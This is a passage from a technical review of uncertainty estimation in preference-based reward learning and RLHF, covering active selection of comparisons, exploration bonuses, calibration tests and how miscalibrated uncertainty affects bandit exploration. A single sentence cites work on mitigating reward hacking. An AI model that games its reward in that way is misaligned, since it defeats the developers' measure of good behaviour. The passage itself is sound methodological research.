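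Asghari and colleagues returned to choice-variance selection without reporting a comparison with double Thompson sampling. The rule can waste labels on poor answers, but this may matter less in their setup, because the language model improves during training and so should write fewer of them.

### When random selection does as well

Other experiments have found much smaller benefits, or none. Many of them use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and used an ensemble of reward heads to choose two of the answers. A large language model compared the two answers in place of a human rater. The researchers used the labels both to fine-tune a model with DPO and to train a new reward model. The table gives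 the improvement on standard tests, where a perfect score is 1.

| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain choice | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against small model, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

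The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuned models and 0.02 for reward models as noise. Choosing the most uncertain pair was therefore no better than choosing at random for reward models, and worse than random for fine-tuning. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random for both.

In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, double Thompson sampling found good answers, but a pair of similarly good answers gives DPO little to learn from. Their reversed version pairs the best answer under one sampled function with the worst under another, which produces a clear contrast. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, it led to better fine-tuned models than random selection did with 60,000.

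For ordinary fine-tuning, though, the best result came from assuming that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model always writes a better answer than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. This shortcut needs no labels or uncertainty estimates, but it produced poor reward models and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

These results conflict less with the Google DeepMind study than they may seem to. In DPO, the pair the rater sees is also the pair the language model learns from. Asghari and colleagues separate these roles, so a question can be uncertain without weakening the training signal. The difference also limits how far theory about reward models applies to language models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of labels needed to learn a reward model, but a better reward model is only one step towards a better language model.

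*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also compared active and random selection for DPO, using AI judges and models of up to seven billion parameters. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that random pairs work well because a pretrained model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough.

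This test is weak evidence against choice-variance selection because it used a different rule. It picked the prompts on which the language model's answers were most random, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty. Active selection did help the least stable model, Gemma-2B. In two sets of harmlessness experiments, random selection lowered the model's accuracy on general tests by an average of about 10 points in one set and 12 in the other, because some runs collapsed, while active selection barely changed it.

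Estimating uncertainty may come to require less computation. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) restrict the posterior to a small number of directions in the space of network weights and update it after each new label with the extended Kalman filter, a method from signal tracking.

### Exploration bonuses in the language model's objective

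Selection can only choose among the answers that the language model happens to write. An exploration bonus changes the training objective so that the model writes more answers of uncertain quality. A common version chooses the reward function that maximises

−(loss on the labels) + α × (highest reward a policy could earn)

with a penalty inside the second term for moving too far from the original model. An unrated answer can have a high reward without contradicting any label, so the bonus makes the model more likely to try it. With DPO this needs no ensemble, because the language model's own probabilities imply a reward for every answer.

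Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that, in the worst case, the number of labels such bonuses need grows exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. This happens because the Bradley-Terry formula flattens out when one answer is much better than the other.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new answer has a reward of 8 or 9. Against an old answer with a reward of 0, it would win 99.97% of comparisons if its reward is 8 and 99.99% if its reward is 9. Against an answer with a reward of 8, it would win 50% or 73%. Telling the two possibilities apart takes roughly 1,200 times as many comparisons with the answer whose reward is 0 as with the one whose reward is 8. Choice-variance selection tends to avoid such one-sided pairs because every reward function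 predicts nearly the same result for them.

SE-POPO, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, bases the bonus on the predicted probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, instead of on the reward. It also periodically replaces the opponent with an improved version of the model, so that comparisons stay close. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels then grows no faster than R_max⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors.

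That is a large improvement for very large R_max, but R⁷ also grows quickly. Ignoring constants, it exceeds exp(R) until R is about 21.5, where the weaker answer would win about once in two billion comparisons. The crossover would come sooner if the exponent in the earlier bounds were a larger multiple of R.

In practice the gains were small. After three rounds of training on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model as the rater, the win rate on new prompts of the same kind was 72.4% for DPO without a bonus, 73.0% for the earlier bonus method XPO, and 73.3% for SE-POPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a public test that corrects for answer length, the scores were 36.1, 38.2 and 40.1, respectively.

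Both bonuses also made answers slightly longer. To save computation, Chen and colleagues left out the part of their bonus that requires fresh answers from the current model. The remaining part rewards the model for making its opponent's answers less likely, which favours longer answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that the full bonus would reduce this effect, but they could not test it.

### Bonuses for robots, and a real rater

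In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) used disagreement between three reward models as an exploration bonus for a simulated robot arm. They trained the models on choices between short clips of the arm, then rewarded it with the models' mean prediction plus β times their standard deviation, with β shrinking over time. The bonus sent the arm towards behaviour that the models had not learned to judge, to make the next clips more informative. Each model could only predict rewards between −1 and 1, which also limited arbitrary offsets between the models.

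A script with access to the true reward replaced the rater. On a task where the arm sweeps an object into a hole, the success rate after 10,000 labels rose from 80% to 100%. On door unlocking, the success rate after 5,000 labels rose from 66% to 80%, but results varied widely across the five runs. *UBP2* (2026) extends the approach to planning, with ensembles that also predict where actions lead and their long-run value.

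The closest evidence from a real rater comes from drone acrobatics. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) combined a randomised version of Liang and colleagues' bonus with a query rule that partly favoured clips on which the reward models disagreed. They first tested the bonus with simulated choices, where it raised the score on a standard walking task from 778 to 829 but lowered the score on the drone task from 281 to 154. When they also reset the worst reward model before each retraining, the drone score rose to 382. Each score is an average of only three runs, and the drone results varied widely.

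One person then made 1,000 choices. Labelling and training took 4 hours and 43 minutes in total, and the resulting policy flew continuous loops on a real drone. Merk and colleagues did not repeat the human experiment with random selection, so we can't tell how many labels were saved by choosing pairs by uncertainty. A simulated rater can also differ considerably from a real one. The same person had designed the reward formula behind the simulated choices, yet the formula agreed with that person's choices on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties.

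## Testing whether the uncertainty can be trusted

Choosing questions by uncertainty saves labels only if the uncertainty is large where the reward model still has much to learn. A developer can check this in advance on comparisons held out from training. The easiest tests to run examine one forecast at a time, and a model can pass all of them and still guide exploration poorly.

### Expected calibration error

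Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far forecasts are from actual frequencies. The developer groups forecasts of similar size and calculates

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the group) × |actual frequency − average forecast|

Suppose a reward model makes 60 forecasts of 0.9, of which 75% come true, and 40 forecasts of 0.6, of which 60% come true. The calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, all of it from the overconfident group. With groups this small, even a perfectly calibrated model would average an error of about 0.04 by chance, so distinguishing two similar models takes thousands of comparisons.

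Preference data need an extra step because datasets often list the rater's chosen answer first. If a developer scored the pairs as stored, the first answer would always win. *RewardUQ* therefore scores each pair in both orders, so if the forecast for one order is 0.9, the forecast for the other is 0.1.

A model that always answers 0.5 is useless, but its calibration error on such a symmetrised set is exactly zero, because each pair contributes one win and one loss. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that good forecasts also have to be sharp, meaning close to 0 or 1. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and sharpness.

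| Forecast for the answer the model favours | How often it wins | ECE | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The model in the last row has the worst calibration error of the three, but its Brier score is far better than that of the model that always answers 0.5.

### Calibration of the bounds

A reward model that estimates its uncertainty gives a range for each reward. *RewardUQ* turns these ranges into bounds on the choice probability. The upper bound compares the first answer's highest plausible reward with the second answer's lowest, and the lower bound does the reverse. Rewards of 2 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 0.5 give bounds of 0.5 and 0.88, as before. The test groups pairs by their upper bound and counts only violations:

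bound error = Σ (share of pairs in the group) × max(actual frequency − average upper bound, 0)

If 30% of pairs have an upper bound of 0.7 but raters choose the first answer in 80% of those pairs, that group exceeds its bound by 0.1. If the other groups stay within their bounds, the error is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. On a symmetrised set, which contains each pair in both orders, the lower bounds give the same result, because a lower bound of p for one order is an upper bound of 1 − p for the other.

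A model can get a perfect score by giving every pair bounds of 0 and 1, which no outcome can violate. It can also get a perfect score by setting both bounds to 0.5 for every pair, because the first answer wins exactly half of the symmetrised comparisons, even if all raters would agree on every pair. The test compares averages over groups, so it can't show whether the gap between the bounds is right for a particular pair.

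### Correlation with the actual error

The next test is whether the model makes larger errors where it is more uncertain. Many applications assume that it does. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, states this assumption explicitly.

Forecasts of raters' preferences are hard to test because raters reveal only their choices. If they split evenly on a pair, even a perfect forecast of 0.5 will look wrong after any single choice. Asking 20 people about the same pair helps, but the estimated split still has a standard error of about 0.11.

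Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used a simulated rater so that they could calculate an ensemble's exact error on every pair of summaries. They trained one reward model on a full set of human choices between summaries and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained the ensemble on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between how much the ensemble's members disagreed and how wrong the ensemble was reached at most 0.36, although a similar ensemble trained on the human labels was well calibrated. More members and larger networks raised the correlation only modestly.

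This figure should be compared with a benchmark below 1, because even perfect uncertainty estimates do not correlate perfectly with the size of the error. Suppose half of a model's errors come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and half from one with standard deviation 3, and the model reports the correct standard deviation for each. Some errors in the uncertain half are still small by chance, so the correlation between the stated uncertainty and the size of the error is only 0.51. A clearer check is to sort the pairs by uncertainty and compare the average size of the errors. In this example, it is 0.8 in the confident half and 2.4 in the uncertain half.

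However, when Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to choose 4,096 human labels, neither Thompson sampling nor choosing the pairs with the most disagreement beat random selection. They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the exact correlation may not carry over to current reward models, but the members of most ensembles still share a starting model.

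Small ensembles also give poor estimates of disagreement among their members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)). This is 71% for five members, 32% for 20 and 14% for 100. With five members, much of the difference in uncertainty between two answers can be due to chance.

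### Unfamiliar inputs

Exploration needs uncertainty to be higher where training data are missing. To test this, a developer can leave out a whole category of prompts, such as programming questions, and train on the rest. The score is the probability that a random programming answer gets a higher uncertainty than a random answer from the categories used in training. Random guessing would score 0.5. Gleave and Irving made a similar split, training on summaries of Reddit posts and keeping 2,284 comparisons of news summaries for testing.

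An answer can get a high uncertainty score just because its embedding is large. In a Bayesian last layer, doubling an embedding doubles the uncertainty, whatever the answer contains. If programming answers have larger embeddings, their uncertainty will be high even after the model has trained on thousands of them. The developer can rule this out by adding programming comparisons to the training data and checking that the uncertainty falls. Training again on the same comparisons should not lower it further.

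The previous test is still needed alongside this one, because uncertainty can rise on unfamiliar inputs without matching the size of the errors. Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran both tests on their value estimates.

### Joint predictions

All the tests so far treat each answer or each comparison separately. Suppose the model believes that two answers each have a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. What the model would learn from a rater's choice between them depends on how the two rewards are correlated.

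| | Always equal | Independent | Always opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible choice probabilities | 0.5 | 0.12, 0.5 or 0.88 | 0.12 or 0.88 |
| Forecast for one rater | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that two raters both pick the first answer | 0.250 | 0.323 | 0.395 |
| Information from one label (bits) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

We learn nothing by asking which answer is better if the rewards are always equal, but the question is well worth asking if they are always opposite. Neither calibration error nor bounds built from separate reward ranges can distinguish these cases, because the forecast for one rater is 0.5 and the bounds run from 0.12 to 0.88 in all of them.

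A joint prediction, the probability of several outcomes together, distinguishes a model whose rewards are always opposite from an ordinary model that forecasts 0.5 for each rater. The model with opposite rewards gives a probability of 0.14 that ten raters all pick the first answer, while the ordinary model gives about 0.001. If the ten raters do agree, the ordinary model gets a much worse joint score.

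*From Predictions to Decisions* shows that joint predictions can matter even for a single decision. In one example, a service recommends two of four films to a user who could be either of two types. One type loves film 1 and dislikes film 2, and the other type does the opposite, so each film has a 50% chance of pleasing the user. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance. A service that evaluates each film separately recommends 3 and 4, and the user dislikes both about 13% of the time. Recommending 1 and 2 almost guarantees that the user enjoys one of them.

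The same paper derives a limit on regret from the accuracy of joint predictions. It covers K slot machines that pay 0 or 1 and a version of Thompson sampling that simulates τ future payouts from each machine. After T pulls, average regret per pull is at most

√(K log K / 2T) + K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)

where ε is the error of the joint prediction, measured as the expected log of the ratio between the correct probability and the predicted one. With K = 10, T = 100,000, τ = 5,000 and ε = 0.005, the three terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1. The guarantee is loose, but accurate separate forecasts give no comparable one.

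In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues measured how much this matters for neural networks. They generated classification problems with random networks, so they knew the true probabilities, and scored several methods on single forecasts and on ten forecasts jointly. The methods included the ensemble with random priors described earlier and Langevin sampling, which approximates the posterior through many noisy training steps and takes far more computation than the others.

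| Method | Calibration error | Error on one forecast | Error on ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods have nearly the same calibration error, and it is highest for the two with the best joint predictions. A developer who chose the method with the lowest calibration error would pick the single network, which does not estimate epistemic uncertainty.

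The researchers then used the methods for Thompson sampling on bandits with 1,000 actions, leaving out Langevin sampling because it was too slow. Regret after 50,000 steps correlated strongly with the joint score but not significantly with the score on single forecasts. The problems were artificial, and the researchers had tuned every method partly on the joint score. The pattern still held when they generated the problems with networks of other widths and types.

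Joint tests need carefully chosen inputs. Ten random comparisons from a large dataset are usually mostly unrelated, so the joint score adds almost nothing to the separate scores. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) instead picks two inputs at random and draws ten outcomes spread over them. In a simple problem with five input dimensions, even 10,000 random inputs barely separated an ideal forecaster from one that always predicted 0.5, while ten outcomes from two inputs were enough. A single input would not work, because a model that wrongly expects all inputs to behave alike would pass. Testing a reward model this way requires either several raters to judge the same two comparisons or a simulated rater.

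### Results from RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* applied the tests of calibration and bounds to four kinds of reward model. Two were ensembles, one of 20 small heads on a frozen language model and one of eight low-rank adapters. The third was a DPO-trained model that used dropout, with 20 random patterns of switched-off units, and the fourth was a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained each on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They then tested them all on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

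The researchers started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork versions with up to 8 billion that were already tuned as reward models. They tested the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because these took more computation.

All four methods were reasonably calibrated. For the general models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, calibration error stayed below 0.1 and bound error below 0.01. Across all sizes, bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. These results are weaker than they appear because the smaller models' forecasts clustered around 0.5, where low calibration error is easy to achieve. The researchers also had to scale the raw uncertainties differently, by 2 for the ensemble of heads and dropout and by 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer, so one standard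 deviation does not mean the same thing in every method.

To rank the methods, they called a prediction confident if the two reward ranges did not overlap. With T right and F wrong predictions, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the score is

C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

No method consistently performed best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The tuned starting models had already trained on about 26 million comparisons, nearly 100 times as many as in the largest of the three datasets, so the extra data may explain much of their advantage.

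Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes decreased.

A high rank doesn't prove that a model's uncertainty is useful, because overconfidence can raise the ranking score. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and is confident in 40 of those 80 and in 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.365. If the developer set every uncertainty to zero, all 100 predictions would count as confident and the score would rise to 0.397.

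*RewardUQ* deliberately left out the last step of using the estimates in a reinforcement learning loop, and its measures cover only one comparison at a time. The results can help a developer reject a badly calibrated reward model, but they don't show which method explores best.

### Recalibration and why it expires

If forecasts of 0.9 come true only 75% of the time, the developer can replace each 0.9 with 0.75. Recalibration means learning such a correction from held-out data. For reward models, a common method is to divide every difference in reward by a constant. A forecast of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 2.20 and a forecast of 0.75 to 1.10, so dividing by 2 fixes the overconfident group in the first example, but it also changes the correct forecasts of 0.6 to 0.55. Calibration error still falls from 0.09 to 0.02, and a more flexible correction could remove the rest.

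Malik and colleagues showed that recalibration can improve decisions. They applied it to a contextual bandit agent that used upper confidence bounds and assumed reward was a weighted sum of the inputs. On two artificial problems where the assumption held, recalibration made no difference. On four real datasets, where the assumption could fail, it raised the average reward, in one case from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. In a simulated supermarket, recalibrating demand forecasts reduced the total of wasted and missing goods from 20,506 to 16,793 units.

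Recalibration cannot fix a model that is uncertain about the wrong state-action pairs. It applies the same correction to all pairs with the same forecast, even if some are familiar and others are not. Multiplying all the interval widths by a constant also leaves their order unchanged, so their rank correlation with error stays the same. Malik and colleagues note that an uncalibrated model may still lead to good decisions if it ranks the actions correctly.

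A correction can also become inaccurate when the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose that 80% of the pairs with a forecast of 0.9 contain familiar kinds of answer, where the forecast comes true 85% of the time, and 20% contain unfamiliar ones, where it comes true 35% of the time. The overall rate is 75%, so recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.75. If exploration then raises the share of unfamiliar pairs to 60%, the forecast comes true only 55% of the time, and the corrected value is too high by 0.20.

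Malik and colleagues handled this by refitting the correction after every round of new data. In RLHF, the held-out comparisons must also be representative. If the system asks people only about its most uncertain pairs, their answers are weak evidence of calibration on the rest. A developer can reserve a small share of labels for random pairs of the current model's answers.

Averages over a whole run can hide the problem too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling all stages of an agent's work concealed overconfidence that appeared only late.

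Better labels may reduce the need for correction. An ordinary label is the same for a 51% preference as for a 99% preference. Hahami and colleagues recommend recording how confident each rater is and training on the Brier score.

### A short checklist

1. Score new comparisons in both orders, and report the Brier score next to the calibration error.
2. Report how wide the bounds are, as well as how often outcomes violate them.
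3. Sort pairs by uncertainty and check that the average error rises, using a simulated rater or many ratings per pair.
4. Leave out a category of prompts. Uncertainty should be higher there, fall after training on that category, and stay steady when training repeats old data.
5. Score about ten choices jointly, spread over two comparisons.
6. Repeat these tests after any change to the starting model, its size or the number of ensemble members.
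7. Recalibrate on random pairs of current answers, and again after each round of exploration.
8. Run the complete system against random selection with the same number of labels.

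## What wrong uncertainty does to exploration

An exploring agent chooses its own data, so wrong uncertainty estimates can keep it from collecting the evidence that would correct them. An overconfident weather forecaster, by contrast, still sees the next day's weather and can discover the mistake. The harm to exploration depends on whether the uncertainty is too small, too large or in the wrong place, and fixing one of these errors can make another worse.

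### Too little uncertainty

Suppose machine A pays 0.5 per pull on average, and the agent knows this exactly. Machine B pays 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pull. After 25 pulls of B, the agent's estimate of its average payout has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1. In about 2% of runs, that estimate is 0.4 or lower. Suppose it is 0.4.

Thompson sampling now pulls B only when the random draw for B exceeds 0.5. With the correct standard deviation of 0.1, this happens about once every 6 rounds. If the agent wrongly uses 0.025, the draw must be four standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once every 31,600 rounds. Each round on A loses 0.1, so the agent loses roughly 3,160 units of reward before it tries B again. Making the standard deviation 4 times too small makes the wait about 5,000 times longer because the tail of a normal distribution falls off so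 fast.

One retry is not enough to correct B's estimate. If every further pull of B gives a reward of exactly 0.6, the estimate takes 25 more pulls to reach 0.5. The table shows the agent's results until then, and the last column shows them with a simple remedy added, in which the agent picks a machine at random in 1% of rounds.

| | Correct width | Width 4 times too small | 4 times too small, with 1% random pulls |
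|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the next pull of B | 6 rounds | 31,600 rounds | 200 rounds |
| Rounds until B's estimate reaches 0.5 | 84 | 53,000 | 1,600 |
| Reward lost by then | 6 | 5,300 | 160 |

Once the agent prefers B, the random pulls cost only 5 units per 10,000 rounds.

The typical symptom is that a few runs go very badly while most go well, which is easy to miss. If each run has a 2.3% chance of going very badly, five test runs will include no bad run 89% of the time.

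A calibration test on the agent's own data can also miss the problem, for a reason Riquelme and colleagues described in their 2018 comparison of bandit methods. An agent that keeps choosing one poor action collects plenty of data on it. Its approximate posterior then agrees with the exact posterior for the same data, because both describe that action well and stay near the prior for the others. The approximation looks good even though regret is already large. A developer therefore has to test the uncertainty on actions the agent has stopped choosing.

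Their networks had only two hidden layers of 100 units, so their ranking of methods is now mainly of historical interest. But this feedback loop does not depend on network size. The loop may also explain why their ensemble failed on the wheel bandit, where one action is safe and another very rarely gives a reward of about 50. They suspect that the large reward was so rare that most ensemble members agreed on the safe action and the agent kept choosing it.

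### Too much uncertainty

Suppose a machine C pays 0.3 on average and the agent has estimated this correctly from 100 pulls. The correct standard deviation for that estimate is 0.05, so a draw for C beats A's 0.5 about once every 31,600 rounds. An agent that uses a standard deviation of 0.2 instead pulls C about once every 6 rounds, and each pull earns 0.2 less on average than pulling A.

The total loss depends on whether the width shrinks. If it stays at 0.2, the agent loses about 0.03 per round forever. If the width shrinks with more data but is always four times too large, the agent needs 1,600 pulls of C to become as certain as it should have been after 100. Those pulls lose 320 units instead of 20, but the loss per round eventually becomes small.

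The waste also grows with the number of poor options. With ten machines like C, each with a width of 0.2, at least one draw exceeds 0.5 in 82% of rounds, so the agent spends most of its time on machines that its own data show to be poor.

Methods commonly make uncertainty too wide or too narrow by ignoring correlations between weights. Suppose a linear reward model has two weights, each with a N(0, 1) prior, and the agent has seen the input (1, 1) 100 times, with a noise variance of 1. The data determine only the sum of the weights, as in the earlier example of two features that were always equal. A full posterior represents this correlation but needs a lot of storage, so many methods treat the weights as independent. They can keep each weight's overall spread, or the smaller spread it would have if the other weight were known. Riquelme and colleagues tested both versions on real data. The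 last two columns give regret as a percentage of the regret from random choice.

| Posterior | Standard deviation for (1, 1) | Standard deviation for (1, −1) | Regret, Statlog data | Regret, Covertype data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.10 | 1.41 | 7.6 | 34.4 |
| Independent, overall spread | 1.00 | 1.00 | 51.3 | 95.5 |
| Independent, smaller spread | 0.14 | 0.14 | 7.5 | 34.4 |
| No exploration | – | – | 11.3 | 35.3 |

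The overall spread is ten times too wide for the one familiar input. On Covertype, this excess uncertainty made the agent almost as bad as random choice. Settings tuned on Statlog reduced the figure to 42.7, still worse than no exploration. The smaller spread did as well as the full posterior on these datasets. But in the two-weight example it is ten times too narrow for the unfamiliar input (1, −1), so it is safe only if such inputs rarely matter.

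In problems with many steps, exploration bonuses can also make an agent explore too much. Ma and Lee warn that small errors in the reward can spread through the agent's long-run values.

A developer can detect overestimated uncertainty by switching exploration off for a while, so that the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If its reward jumps, the agent had already learned enough to do better, and its uncertainty estimates should be reduced. If its reward stays poor, it probably lacks data. Adding random actions would help an agent that lacks data, but would waste even more steps if the uncertainty estimates are too large.

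### Why a small error can be enough

These examples involve errors of a factor of four or more. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that even a small error in approximating the posterior can do harm if it recurs in every round.

Their results cover a family of measures called α-divergences, which includes two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Π is the exact posterior and Q the approximation, these are

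KL(Π, Q) = average of log(Π/Q), weighted by Π

KL(Q, Π) = average of log(Q/Π), weighted by Q

KL(Π, Q) is large when Q leaves out possibilities that are plausible under Π, while KL(Q, Π) is large when Q includes possibilities that Π has almost ruled out. So an approximation can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Take two machines, and suppose A pays 0.1 more than B. In every round, let Q take a tenth of the probability that Π gives to "A is better" and move it to "B is better". KL(Π, Q) then never exceeds −log 0.9, or about 0.105, however certain the exact posterior becomes. But the agent pulls B in at least 10% of rounds, so it loses at least 1,000 units over 100,000 rounds. In general, if this kind of approximation has an error of ε and the machines' payouts differ by Δ, the loss per round is at least

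Δ × (1 − exp(−ε))

A smaller ε reduces the loss per round, but total regret still grows in proportion to time. The regret of exact Thompson sampling grows no faster than the square root of time under standard conditions.

An equally small error in KL(Q, Π) can cause under-exploration. Suppose A is better, but the prior gives "B is better" a probability of 0.9 and Q excludes "A is better". Then KL(Q, Π) is again 0.105, and the agent always pulls B. The example requires an unusual prior, in which learning B's payout rate reveals nothing about the gap between the machines. Pulling B then leaves the posterior at 0.9, so the error never grows, and the agent loses 10,000 units over 100,000 rounds.

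Both results show only that regret can grow without slowing. They also explain the two independent posteriors in the table above. Keeping each weight's overall spread minimises KL(Π, Q), which can be small even when Q leads to too much exploration, while keeping the smaller spread minimises KL(Q, Π), which can be small even when Q leads to too little. Variational inference usually minimises KL(Q, Π) and is often criticised for underestimating uncertainty.

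### When random actions help

Adding random actions has a guarantee only for under-exploration. Phan and colleagues let the agent pick a random machine with a probability that falls towards zero slowly enough for the total number of random pulls to keep growing. A probability of 1/t in round t meets this condition and adds only about 12 random pulls in the first 100,000 rounds. Average regret per round then tends to zero as long as KL(Q, Π) stays below some fixed limit, however large.

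This works because the random pulls eventually make the exact posterior almost certain of the best machine. If an approximation kept giving a fixed share of its probability to another machine, its KL(Q, Π) would grow without limit, so the approximation has to follow the posterior. KL(Π, Q) doesn't force this, as the example with the moved tenth shows.

The simulations match the theory. One used two machines that paid 0.6 and 0.5 on average, with a prior that favored the worse one, and multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by either 4.5 or 0.3. Over 1,000 runs of 100 rounds, both changes increased average regret. Adding random pulls reduced regret when the posterior had been narrowed, but not when it had been widened. In a problem with 50 machines, random pulls also helped an ensemble of five models and a version of variational inference that ignored correlations.

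In a further test, the agent still chose its actions with the approximation but updated its posterior on data that exact Thompson sampling had collected. Regret fell sharply for the methods that explored too little and hardly changed for the wide version, so the narrow methods' high regret had come mainly from the data they failed to collect. Exact Thompson sampling is not available for a large neural network, but a developer can run a similar test by training the network on data that include many random actions and checking whether its choices improve.

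A stricter limit on the approximation error can also protect the agent. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It notes that regret can still grow in proportion to time when only one α-divergence is limited, and proves that a stronger condition on the error preserves regret's usual growth rate. The condition applies to any approximation method, but a developer would have to show that a particular network meets it.

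### Wrong priors

A wrong prior is less harmful than an error that recurs in every round, because the agent starts with it once and then updates on real data. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Compared with Thompson sampling under the correct prior, the expected total reward changes by at most

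2 × H² × ε × B

where H is the number of rounds and B is the largest possible difference between the machines' average rewards. The distance between the priors, ε, is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event.

With H = 10, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the limit is 2 units out of a possible 10. One factor of H appears because every round adds a chance for the wrong prior to change the agent's choice. Over 10 rounds, the probability that the run goes differently is at most 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2. The other factor appears because a run that goes differently can lose up to H × B = 10 units. From 50 rounds on, the limit is at least the most the agent could lose, so it provides no information.

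The researchers constructed priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, a quarter of the limit, in problems with many more machines than rounds, so a better proof could lower the limit by at most a factor of about four. In long runs, the data should eventually correct the prior if it gives the truth some probability. The limit is therefore most useful for short tasks, such as recommending a few articles to a new visitor before they leave a news site.

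The limit also depends on how the agent uses the posterior. A more optimistic version of Thompson sampling draws k reward functions and picks the action with the highest reward under any of them. This makes the limit k times as large, so extra optimism can make an agent more sensitive to its prior.

When an agent faces many similar tasks, it can learn the prior from earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this with six machines in two groups of three, where payouts within a group had a correlation of 0.9 and each task lasted 10 rounds. The agent explored at random in the early tasks, then used the prior it had estimated. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, an agent that had learned both the averages and the correlations did nearly as well as one with the correct prior. An agent that learned only the averages levelled off much lower. But the number of tasks the guarantee requires grows with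 the fourth power of the number of machines if the agent must learn the correlations, compared with the square if it already knows them.

### The noisy-TV problem

An agent can also have high uncertainty about things it cannot learn. Many exploration methods give the agent a bonus for observations it predicts badly, on the assumption that errors show where it lacks data. That assumption fails when the observations are random.

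Suppose an agent predicts the tosses of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, no matter how much data the agent has. But the variance of the agent's estimate of the coin's bias, starting from a flat prior, falls from 0.083 to 0.0025 after 97 tosses that split almost evenly. An agent with a bonus for squared error earns 0.25 per toss forever. If the nearest unexplored room is ten steps away and brings a one-off bonus of 1, walking there averages only 0.1 per step, so the agent keeps tossing the coin.

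Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that stops in front of a television showing static. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Random noise is especially hard for the agent to ignore when the agent can switch it on, as if holding the remote control. A common defence is to predict only the features of an observation that the agent's actions affect, but this does not exclude noise that an action triggers.

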